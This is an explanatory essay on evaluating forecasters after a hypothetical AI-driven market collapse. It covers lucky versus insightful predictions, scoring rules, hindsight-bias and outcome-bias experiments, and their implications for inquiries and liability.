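Some forecasters will look good by chance, even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose 200 people who know nothing about AI each pick one of the next ten years at random and predict a collapse in it. If one collapse happens in that decade, about 20 people will have named the right year. (Real guessers would probably bunch around a few years, so the number who were right would depend more on when the collapse happened.) Each of the 20 could produce a dated prediction, and the other 180 would have no reason to remind anyone of theirs.

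Asking for more detail reduces the number of people who are right by luck, but doesn't eliminate them. If everyone also picks one of five possible causes at random, about four people will get both the year and the cause right. A second success isn't conclusive either. If all 200 guess again for the following decade and another collapse happens, about two will have got the year right both times, and the chance that at least one person will have done so is 87 per cent.

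### Denrell and Fang's economists

If the people who called a disaster were only lucky, they would be no better at forecasting than anyone else. Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such people may be worse. They supported this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts that professional economists gave to the Wall Street Journal.

The Journal regularly asked about 50 economists to forecast figures such as inflation and unemployment. Denrell and Fang used the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 to compare how well each economist predicted extreme outcomes with how accurate they were overall (Keohane, 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*). They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 per cent above or below the average prediction. The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse overall records.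 The analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six, had by far the worst overall record. Denrell told Harvard Business Review that this analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5 per cent on average, against 17.4 per cent for the others (Denrell, 2013, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*).

The economist Sung Won Sohn, for example, visited a Californian company that could not make its $250 jeans fast enough to meet demand. He decided that people must have plenty of money and raised his inflation forecast, while most of his colleagues expected low inflation. He was right, and came top of the Journal's ranking. In the two previous rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

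According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang's explanation is that people who overreact to what they hear are more likely to make extreme forecasts. In a hypothetical example of this effect, outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of 1, and two forecasters receive the same report about each outcome. Each report is the true value plus a random error, also with a variance of 1. Half of the variation in the reports is error, so the best forecast is half the reported value. The careful forecaster gives that figure, while the overreacting forecaster repeats the report. Anything above 2 counts as extreme, which covers about 2 per cent of outcomes.

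| | Careful | Overreacting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of extreme outcomes forecast as extreme | 6% | 64% |
| Share of extreme forecasts that came true | 61% | 18% |

The overreacting forecaster is no more accurate overall than someone who ignores the reports and always predicts zero, but correctly calls about ten times as many extreme outcomes as the careful forecaster. Anyone who compared the two only on extreme outcomes would therefore choose the worse forecaster.

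The evidence from the Journal is less dramatic. It covers only three years of forecasts, which is a short record, as a critical post on the blog Daily Speculations pointed out. The post gave the correlation between economists' success at calling extremes and their average error as 0.53, which would explain only about 28 per cent of the variation in error and leave room for many exceptions. It also objected that the two measures are bound to be related, because an economist who often strays far from the consensus will have more big hits and more big misses. That is true, but it is largely Denrell and Fang's point.

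Whether poor judgement was the cause is less certain. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), who studied the Journal's panel in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, noted work suggesting that professional forecasters may have incentives to be more extreme than accuracy alone would justify. Some of the bold economists may have known they were exaggerating. Whether they did makes little difference to someone deciding whom to trust after a collapse.

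### Scoring the whole record

The obvious remedy is to score everything a forecaster predicted, including the forecasts for quiet years, and Lerch and colleagues think this is arguably the only one. It ranks forecasters correctly in both their simulation and the 50-year example. It can still go wrong when the forecasts are of quantities, such as the size of a loss. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors on such forecasts include so many huge outliers that their average may never converge. Brier scores avoid this problem because they can't exceed 1.

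A judge with the whole record should also group the forecasts by what the forecaster predicted rather than by what happened. Tichy illustrates this with a supermarket. If managers look only at the items that sold nothing on a given day, every forecast will look too high, because nobody can forecast sales below zero. Forecasts for the best-selling items will mostly look too low. Neither finding shows that the forecasts were bad, because the managers created the pattern by choosing items according to their sales. They should instead take all the items that were forecast to sell, say, ten and check whether they sold about ten on average.

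Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts the yearly risk of collapse at 1 per cent in 900 ordinary years and 20 per cent in 100 fragile ones. About nine collapses will come in the ordinary years and 20 in the fragile ones. Judges who look only at the 29 years with collapses will find that the average forecast was only about 14 per cent, and that in nine cases the forecaster had put the risk at 1 per cent. They might well call this complacent. If they checked all 1,000 forecasts, they would find that collapses followed 1 per cent of the 1 per cent forecasts and 20 per cent of the 20 per cent forecasts, so the forecaster had judged the risk correctly.

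### Giving more weight to disasters

People might reasonably object that a collapse matters far more than a quiet year, so a forecast about it should count for more. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the score in a collapse year by some weight $w$. This turns out to encourage dishonesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance of collapse is $b$ and states $p$, the expected score is

$$w\,b\,(1-p)^2 + (1-b)\,p^2$$

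which is lowest when

$$p = \frac{wb}{wb + 1 - b}$$

With no extra weight ($w = 1$), the best answer is $b$, the forecaster's real belief. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". If the collapse year is counted 49 times ($w = 49$), a forecaster who believes the chance is 2 per cent does best by answering exactly 50 per cent, like the alarmist in the 50-year example.

There are ways to emphasise disasters without this effect. They require the forecaster to give a probability for every possible size of outcome, not just for whether a collapse happens. One of them, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, is

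$$\int w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome of $z$ or less, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the actual outcome $y$ was $z$ or less and 0 if it was higher. For each threshold $z$, say a market loss of 30 per cent, the formula takes the Brier score for the forecast of whether the loss would exceed $z$, then adds these scores up, giving more weight to larger thresholds. The weights depend on the threshold and not on what happened, so quiet years count too, and a forecaster who keeps predicting enormous losses gets a worse score. When Lerch and colleagues applied this score to the highest 5 per cent of the range in their simulation, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

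The advantage disappears when the data contain hardly any disasters. If none of the observed losses reaches the range the judge cares about, the forecaster who gave that range the lowest probability gets the best score, even if that probability was far too low. In one experiment with 100 observations, Lerch and colleagues found that as they moved the threshold further out, tests based on weighted scores increasingly favoured a forecast that understated the extremes. Ordinary unweighted scores often worked at least as well. If the question is only whether a collapse will happen, there is just one threshold, so there are no others to weight it against.

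The logarithmic score, another unweighted score, penalises forecasters who rule out a collapse completely, but only after one has happened. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. After a collapse, a forecaster who had said 0 per cent would get an infinitely bad score, whereas the 2 per cent forecaster would get 3.9 using natural logarithms.

A sudden AI-driven collapse may happen once or never, which is too seldom for any scoring method to check a forecaster's calibration. Judges can learn more from forecasts of smaller, more frequent events, such as outages or market disruptions caused by AI agents, if skill at predicting those carries over to collapses, which it may not.

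The Forecasting Research Institute tried another substitute in its tournament on catastrophic risks. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the institute measured how well participants predicted each other's views, and that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This skill can be measured long before any catastrophe, but predicting what other people think is different from predicting what will happen, and everyone could be wrong about the risks.

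### What one correct call proves

A correct call is still some evidence of insight, especially if the forecaster also explained how the collapse would happen. Bayes' rule shows how much it should count:

$$\frac{P(\text{insight} \mid \text{correct call})}{P(\text{luck} \mid \text{correct call})} = \frac{P(\text{insight})}{P(\text{luck})} \times \frac{P(\text{correct call} \mid \text{insight})}{P(\text{correct call} \mid \text{luck})}$$

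Suppose that four of the 200 people who each named a year had insight that gave each of them a 50 per cent chance of naming the right one. After the collapse, about two of these four will have named the right year, along with about 20 of the other 196, who were guessing. Someone who named the right year therefore has about a 9 per cent chance of having insight, up from 2 per cent before the collapse.

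Forecasters can also be judged on whether they named the right cause. If people with insight pick the right one of the five 80 per cent of the time, and guessers 20 per cent, someone who got both the year and the cause right has about a 29 per cent chance of having insight. That is a big increase, but luck is still the more likely explanation. The result depends heavily on how common insight was, and if 40 of the 200 had it, the figure would be 83 per cent. People may therefore disagree about whether a successful forecaster was lucky because they disagree about how many people could have known.

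A correct mechanism counts for much less if the prediction was vague. Guessers who said only that AI would destabilise the markets would be right almost as often as experts, so the last fraction in Bayes' rule would be close to 1 and the odds would barely change. The reasoning also has to be sound. Sohn was right about inflation, but demand for one company's jeans was very weak evidence for a forecast about the American economy.

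The number of other bold predictions a forecaster has made matters at least as much. Someone who predicts a collapse every year is certain to be right in the year it comes, which makes them twice as likely to call it correctly as the people with insight in the example, who had only a 50 per cent chance. In the example of the two forecasters who received the same reports, the odds are about 10 to 1 that a correct extreme forecast came from the one who overreacts. This is why Denrell and Fang's result is compatible with the Bayesian argument. A specific prediction that comes true should raise our opinion of someone who rarely makes them, but it may lower our opinion of someone who makes them all the time.

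In the interview, Denrell went further and said that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all, and that even two are more likely to be a fluke. He may be right about two, because in the example with four insightful people, someone who named the right year in two separate decades would have only about a 34 per cent chance of having insight. But that is 17 times the starting figure, so the two successes are still some evidence of insight.

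## Experiments on hindsight bias

The calculations about lucky and insightful forecasters assume that the judges know how likely a collapse seemed beforehand. But the judges will often have to estimate this after they know what happened. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome distorts such estimates.

### Fischhoff's vignettes

Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known experiments as part of his doctoral research at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975), students read a passage of about 150 words from a history book on the war that began in November 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to the passage, the Gurkhas had about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely and the mountains suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and most suffered minor defeats. The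 students then assigned probabilities to four possible outcomes, adding up to 100 per cent.

One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that stated an outcome as fact, a different one for each group. The British won, so Fischhoff misled three of these four groups.

| Outcome | Average probability from students who read no outcome | Average probability from students who read that this outcome happened |
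|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each group thought the passage pointed towards the ending it had read, whether or not that ending was true. Fischhoff found the same pattern with three other passages, one about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two about psychotherapy patients. All versions of the experiment together gave 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In every one, being told an outcome raised the probability readers gave it, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds.

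The students also reinterpreted the evidence. On a seven-point scale of importance, those who had read that the British won gave an average of 5.8 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.1.

This first experiment doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. An outcome is evidence about the situation that produced it, so someone who learns that the Gurkhas won may reasonably decide that mountains favour raiders more than she had thought. Fischhoff accepted this, but it would be a mistake for her to believe that she would have seen it without being told who won. He tested for that mistake in two further experiments.

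In the second experiment, 80 students read the passages with an outcome attached and had to answer as if they did not know it. On average, they still rated the stated outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't known it. The instruction to ignore the outcome had removed less than two points of the original shift, and that reduction could have been due to chance.

The third experiment most resembles what happens after a disaster, when people ask what a regulator or an executive should have seen. Another 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome gave guesses for it that were 8.7 points higher than those of students who hadn't. They expected strangers to have foreseen an outcome that they knew only because Fischhoff had told them.

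Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism" and concluded that people are largely unaware of it. He acknowledged that his results would look the same if people knew the outcome had influenced them but couldn't undo the influence. Their judgements would be equally wrong either way.

### Remembering forecasts of Nixon's trips

The vignettes compare different groups of people, so they don't show whether people misremember their own forecasts. To test this, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972 (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). Before each trip, they asked Israeli students for the probabilities of 15 possible results, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Soviet police arresting a group of Jews who tried to speak to him. Some time after the trips, they asked the students to write down the probabilities they had originally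 given. They had not warned the students that they would need to remember anything.

Among students questioned after two weeks, 67 per cent mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. Among those questioned after three months or more, 84 per cent did. Random errors of memory would have raised the remembered probabilities about as often as they lowered them. The effect was much weaker for events that students believed had not happened, with only 57 per cent mostly remembering lower probabilities than they had given. These percentages are shares of students and don't show how large their errors were. The students questioned early and late also came from different classes, so the delay may not explain the whole difference between them.

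The students had been surprised more often than they remembered. They believed that 10 per cent of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. Hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30 per cent chance had happened.

Hindsight bias can make people worse at preparing for the next surprise. Suppose an official put the risk of an outage at 30 per cent and did nothing. After the outage, she remembers having said 50 per cent, and resolves to prepare in future for any risk she rates that high. The next time she rates a risk at 30 per cent, she will again do nothing, even though that is the rating she actually gave the outage.

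### Two replications that disagree

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's finding have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated his second experiment and found a clear effect. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff about predictions. In that design, people who know the first result of a scientific experiment tend to give higher odds that later trials will repeat it than people who only consider that result as a possibility. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in the preprint *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in Brazil, following a plan they had registered in advance, and found no significant difference between the groups.

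| Replication | Experiment repeated | Participants | Average effect ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first study | Fischhoff's second | 890 | 0.60 |
| Chen and colleagues, second study | Slovic and Fischhoff's first | 608 | 0.40 |
| Seda and colleagues | Fischhoff's second | 431 | 0.12 |

The effect size $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.60 means that about 73 per cent of people who don't know the outcome give it a lower probability than the average person who does. With a $d$ of 0.12, the figure is 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if there were no effect.

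The Brazilian figure of 0.12 comes from an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons. Seda and colleagues give its 95 per cent confidence interval as 0.07 to 0.37, which is probably a misprint, because 0.12 is not its midpoint. If the upper limit is right, a symmetrical interval would start at –0.13. The true effect could then be zero, though even the upper limit is far below 0.60.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online database of replications, lists two failed replications and one successful replication of Fischhoff's paper. The second failure, by Pinto (2024), also looked at symptoms of depression, and its main result is worded almost identically to that of the Brazilian study. The two may describe the same data, so it is safer to count them as one failure.

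The smaller sample probably doesn't explain that failure. If the Brazilian participants were divided equally among five groups, as in Fischhoff's design, each group had about 86 people. Comparisons between two groups of that size would be statistically significant about 97 per cent of the time if the true effect were 0.60, and about 72 per cent of the time if it were 0.39. Several failures in a row would therefore be unlikely even if the true effect were 0.39.

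Since both teams were repeating the same experiment, the explanation may lie in the participants, the translation or the choice of passage. Fischhoff's own results make the passage a plausible explanation. In his second experiment, the Gurkha story produced an average shift of only about one point, against about 12 points for the other three stories. He attributed this to sampling error, and he may have been right, since the same story produced a shift of about nine points in his third experiment. Still, a replication that relied mainly on the Gurkha story would be repeating the weakest part of the original. These explanations will remain guesses until somebody tests the same materials on several populations at once.

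Hindsight bias is probably real but modest on average, and it varies a good deal between settings. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined 122 studies in 1991 and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely, equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.35. Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found an average $d$ of 0.39. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of those who don't. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so the true average may be lower.

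### Three forms of the bias

"Hindsight bias" covers at least three errors. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, separate distorted memory ("I said it would happen"), felt inevitability ("It had to happen") and felt foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"). After a crash among AI trading agents, a bank supervisor who had put the risk at 5 per cent might remember saying 15. A historian might decide the crash had been bound to happen, and a columnist might believe she had seen it coming.

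Each of these errors can occur without the others. The students in the Nixon study misremembered their own forecasts, but the people who read the vignettes had made none. Blank and Nestler reported in 2006 that people looking back on Leipzig's Olympic bid could see its outcome as both inevitable and unforeseeable. That combination makes sense if someone thinks the causes were powerful but hidden, as many people did after the revolutions of 1989. An inquiry should therefore ask separately what people remember having said, how likely the event was, and who could have foreseen it.

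Distorted memory may be partly a side effect of learning. When people hear how something ended, they connect the ending to what they already know, and the facts that fit it become easier to recall. In a 1999 study by Linda Carli, participants read a story about a man and a woman, which for some of them ended in rape. A week later, those participants misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending. The process can also be useful. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the bias occurred even when people learned facts only about other objects of the same kind, and that their estimates for new objects also improved. For example, a person who learns the populations of several countries will guess better about the next one, but may also misremember her earlier guesses as closer to the truth.

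People seem to find past events inevitable mainly because they have explained them. Before a market crash, people can usually see many possible causes, any of which might lead nowhere. After the crash, they tend to trace a single chain of causes back from it. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one could have got lost on the way in. Roese and Vohs conclude that hindsight bias is stronger when the explanation makes a better story.

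The feeling that "I knew it" depends on how easily an explanation comes to mind and on what people want to believe. In several studies, participants who had to give two reasons for an outcome showed more bias than those who had to give ten. Ten reasons are hard to find, and people took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had not been so obvious. When experimenters encouraged them to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, the difference between the groups disappeared. People also like to think that the world is predictable, and those with a stronger need for control tend to show more bias.

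Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) point out in *Hindsight Bias* that no single theory accounts for all these results. Different processes may dominate in different experiments, which could be one reason effect sizes vary so much.

### Surprise and self-protection

People sometimes show less hindsight bias after a very surprising event, perhaps because they remember being surprised. But surprise also makes them look for an explanation, and if they find a convincing one, the bias can be larger than after an ordinary event. If they don't find one, they are more likely to conclude that nobody could have known. In Fischhoff's first experiment, the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more its estimated odds rose once students read that it had happened. A short passage with a few suggestive facts makes it easy to explain almost any ending.

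After an AI-driven collapse, the bias might therefore grow over time. In the first days, while nobody understood what had happened, many people might admit they were astonished. A year later, after investigators had published a clear sequence of causes, the same people might find it hard to believe anyone had missed the signs. No experiment has studied the bias after a disaster of this kind, so this is only a prediction from the laboratory results.

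Responsibility can reverse the bias. Several studies found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, but others found more. Roese and Vohs suggest the difference depends on whether people feel they had control. Someone who made the failed decision has a reason to say nobody could have seen the failure coming, while a bystander can look clever by saying it was obvious. When Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his disappointed supporters, who were mostly bystanders in this sense, showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. After an AI collapse, the responsible company's executives might well call it unforeseeable while commentators called it obvious, and both could be sincere. Outcomes also affect blame in other ways, including in court, but that is a separate effect from misjudging how predictable an event was.

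Expertise doesn't reliably protect against the bias either. The 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but the 2004 one, which used more studies of expertise and defined it more strictly, found no relation. In theory, experts who remember their earlier judgements accurately should have less need to reconstruct them. That would help with the first form of the bias, but an expert who remembers her forecast perfectly can still think the event was bound to happen.

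### Warnings and alternative endings

Telling people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. According to *I knew it all along*, Fischhoff found in a 1977 study that the effect persisted even when participants knew about it and were told to avoid it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he concluded that warnings have "no discernible effect", but that helping people to reconstruct their earlier point of view might work. Blank and colleagues were slightly more positive, crediting warnings with limited success. Reminding the members of an inquiry about hindsight bias at the start would probably do almost nothing to prevent it.

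Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently can reduce hindsight bias. In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, physicians read a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses had proved correct. Those who first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. The exercise makes people notice facts that fitted other outcomes, which they would otherwise overlook once they knew the result.

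Imagining how an event might have gone differently reduces hindsight bias only within limits. People who struggle to think of ten alternatives may conclude that the event could hardly have gone differently. Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three. The type of alternative also matters. "She would have won if she had trained harder" describes a different result, but it also gives a neat reason for the defeat, which tends to make the defeat look more predictable. Similarly, saying that a bank would have survived if it had tested its trading agents might convince people that its collapse had been obvious.

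Detailed alternatives can also push people too far in the other direction. In 2001, Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow published studies in which experts judged how the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 might have ended. The experts gave war a higher total probability when they considered a list of specific ways the crisis could have led to it than when they considered war as a single possibility. Their probabilities for peace and war could then add up to more than 100 per cent. For example, an expert might give war a 15 per cent chance, then give four particular routes to it 10 per cent each. Those answers are inconsistent, because four of the routes to war can't together be more likely than war itself.

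The experts were judging a disaster that had been avoided. After a disaster that did happen, the same exercise could make it seem less likely than it had been. A company that wanted to call a collapse unforeseeable could describe twenty vivid ways it might not have happened. A safer method is to ask for the total probability first, keep the list short, and check that the answers add up to 100 per cent.

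### Written forecasts

A written forecast can correct a distorted memory, but only if someone rereads it. The students in the Nixon study had written their forecasts down and still misremembered them. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecast before the trips to imagine what they would have predicted. These students showed about as much bias as those who had made forecasts, so writing a forecast down seems to have given little protection by itself. Even after rereading their forecasts, students might still have felt that the results had been inevitable.

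Scientists keep a record of this kind when they preregister a study by publishing their predictions and methods before they collect the data. Supporters often say this protects researchers from hindsight bias. Blank and five colleagues (2026) tested this claim on 351 people presenting posters at scientific conferences, as Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. If the claim were true, presenters who had preregistered should have found their results less expected than those who had not, because they had a record of their uncertainty. The correlation was –0.01, which is practically zero. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had probably overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

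That conclusion may be right, but the study is weak evidence for it. The presenters reported only afterwards how expected their results seemed, so their reports cannot show how much their views had changed. Presenters who had preregistered may also have been testing different kinds of ideas from those who hadn't. And with 351 people, a true correlation of about 0.1 could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that keeping a record automatically improves its author's judgement. A dated record remains valuable because other people can check it.

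### From a short story to a real catastrophe

The vignettes are good evidence that knowing an outcome changes people's judgement. Fischhoff assigned the endings at random, and most were false, so the students who rated them as likely can't have been recognising something foreseeable. A study of an actual disaster could not separate the effect of knowing the outcome from real foreseeability as cleanly, because the disaster might have been predictable.

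The vignettes are poor evidence of how large the bias would be after a collapse. In Fischhoff's first experiment, being told an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. With the same shift, informed people who had put a collapse at 5 per cent would afterwards judge it to have been about 10 per cent likely. Even the largest shift, which multiplied the odds by 3.5, would raise 5 per cent only to about 16 per cent. Only about 2 per cent of the students who had read an outcome called it certain. The vignettes therefore don't support the common idea that hindsight makes remote risks look certain, but they can't rule it out either, since none of the outcomes had an average probability below 6 per cent to begin with.

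Hindsight bias could be stronger or weaker after a real catastrophe. People would hear about it for months from reporters and investigators with good reason to assemble a clear story, which would probably make it seem more inevitable than a 150-word passage about Nepal could make its outcome seem. They might also have lost money or jobs. But some would remember their own surprise, and emails and dated forecasts would contradict the worst distortions. The students were also given four possible outcomes, whereas many people would never have considered a collapse before it happened, so they would have to invent an earlier probability rather than misremember one.

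The largest difference between Fischhoff's experiments and an inquiry after a collapse is that he always had a group of students who didn't know the outcome. Their answers showed how likely it looked without hindsight, and he could measure the bias only by comparing the other students' answers with theirs. Such a group would be very hard to find after a collapse that made news everywhere, so an inquiry would have to rely on forecasts that people had written down beforehand, or on assessors who had not learned the outcome.

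## How outcomes change blame and credit

Even if an inquiry could establish exactly how likely a collapse had seemed beforehand, it would still have to decide whether the people in charge had acted sensibly given that probability. To judge that, it needs a standard that doesn't depend on what happened next.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

American negligence law has such a standard, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. According to *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), it makes people liable for leaving out a precaution if the cost of the precaution, $B$, is less than the probability of harm, $P$, multiplied by the loss, $L$:

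$$B < P \times L$$

A hypothetical payments company could keep a separate backup system for $1 million a year. An outage without the backup would cost $100 million, and the chance of one is 2 per cent a year. The expected loss without the backup is therefore $2 million a year, twice what the backup costs. The company should pay for it, even though it won't need the backup in 98 years out of 100.

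A chief executive who cancels the backup will probably look clever. If she stays for ten years, she has an 82 per cent chance of leaving before any outage, having saved $10 million. But if the chance of an outage were only 0.5 per cent a year, cancelling would be the right decision, even if an outage came a week later.

A rough estimate of the risk can be enough to apply the rule. The backup is worth buying at any probability above 1 per cent, so experts who put the risk at 2 per cent and at 20 per cent should give the same advice. The example assumes that the backup works perfectly. If it prevented only half the loss, its benefit would exactly equal its cost. But a company that an outage would bankrupt might reasonably pay more than the rule suggests.

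### The same operation with two endings

People who know how a decision turned out often judge its quality by the result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. This is called outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias, which distorts people's estimates of how likely the outcome was, because it can affect even people who know the exact probability. Lerch and colleagues quote a 1607 epigram in which John Owen complained that people call Ancus wise when his bad plan ends happily, and would call even Cato a fool if a prudent plan ended badly.

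In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people judge the same decision differently when its outcome changes. Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to –3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version, and the man died in another. In two further versions, the patient made the decision himself, with the same two outcomes.

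In Baron and Hershey's study, students rated seven matched pairs of cases and gave the versions that ended well an average of 0.70 points more. They rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9 per cent, and the two equally in the rest. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven had shown the same bias in their ratings.

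In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, following a plan they had registered in advance. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating from memory, as some of the original students had.

| Study | Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
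| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | –0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effect sizes in the replication were 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, far above the average for hindsight bias. But they come from a single story, and the changed design makes them hard to compare with the original results. Neither study included a version that left out the outcome, so it is unclear whether people give extra credit for success, extra blame for failure, or both. Even when the operation failed, people in the replication leaned towards calling the decision correct.

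A more serious doubt is that some participants may not have been making a mistake by their own standards. Most people in the replication thought they should take the outcome into account, and only 44 said they probably or definitely should not. Those 44 still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. The others' ratings may reflect a considered view of what makes a decision good. That view is wrong if the cost-loss rule is right, but reminding people to be fair would not change it.

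Baron and Hershey's other experiments make the bias harder to explain away. In one, a man turned down an 80 per cent chance of $300 and took a certain $200. On a scale from –30 to 30, students rated his decision 15.1 on average when told the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when told it would have won. A bank that refuses to use AI trading agents might likewise get more credit for its caution if its rivals' agents later crash.

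In another experiment, students imagined a classmate drawing cards on behalf of both of them, with each red card winning them $20 each. In both versions, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then from an ordinary one. Switching decks made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck was mostly black, but not after a red card. The classmate therefore chose better in the version where both draws lost. Yet the students' willingness to let the classmate choose for them again followed the outcome. After two losses, 12 students became less willing and three became more willing. After two wins, 13 became more willing and one became less willing.

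### A drawbridge before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski tested the cost-loss rule by showing 76 Stanford students a slide show with recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the students only had to decide whether the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent a year.

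One group heard the testimony as a planning hearing, before the city had decided. The others heard nearly the same testimony as a trial. In the trial version, the city had not hired an operator, a barge and ice had blocked the river under the bridge during the bridge's first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The judge told these students to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

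| Group | Said the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|
| Before the flood | 24% (6 of 25) |
| After the flood | 58% (15 of 26) |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 56% (14 of 25) |

Across the two trial groups, 57 per cent of the students held the city liable for its choice, while 24 per cent of the students at the hearing would have chosen differently. Because there were so few students, the true gap between these figures could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

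The judge reminded the third group that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. This warning made almost no difference. But unlike the participants in Arkes's successful experiment, the group didn't have to state any alternatives. The groups were also so small that a fairly large benefit could have gone undetected.

The gap alone doesn't show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski accepted that people may underestimate the likelihood of things that haven't happened yet. Here, the students at the hearing were probably closer to the truth. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8 per cent, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. But those records predate the bridge, which could trap ice, so a careful person could have put the chance above 10 per cent.

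It is also unclear how much of the effect came from hindsight bias and how much from outcome bias. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, a legal article, says both make people judge earlier conduct more harshly. Students who held the city liable put the yearly risk at about 18 per cent on average, close to the 16 per cent given by students at the hearing who wanted an operator. Some jurors may have decided the city was to blame and then picked a figure above 10 per cent. Real juries would also discuss the case and hear that the plaintiff has to prove it, which might reduce the gap.

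If courts do judge this way, companies have a reason to spend too much on safety. A firm that expects a jury to treat a 5 per cent risk as a 15 per cent risk will buy precautions that the cost-loss rule doesn't justify.

### Leaders of small and large groups

The students in the drawbridge experiment at least knew what the precaution was and what it cost. People judging a leader often know little more than how well the group did, which may depend mainly on circumstances the leader didn't choose.

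The economist Roberto Weber illustrates this with a game in which a team is only as good as its weakest member. In the version that Weber (2015) describes in *The Economics of Effective Leadership*, each worker chooses an effort $e$ from 0 to 100. If $m$ is the lowest effort anyone in the group chooses, the payoffs in his example follow the formula

$$\text{payoff} = 100 + 2m - e$$

If everyone gives full effort, each worker gets 200. A worker who gives full effort while a colleague does nothing gets zero, and a worker who does nothing always gets 100.

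Suppose each colleague has a 95 per cent chance of giving full effort and otherwise does nothing. In a group of two, a worker who gives full effort can expect 190. In a group of 15, the chance that all 14 colleagues give full effort is only 49 per cent, so the expected payoff falls to about 98. Doing nothing is then slightly better, even though each colleague is as likely to give full effort as in the small group.

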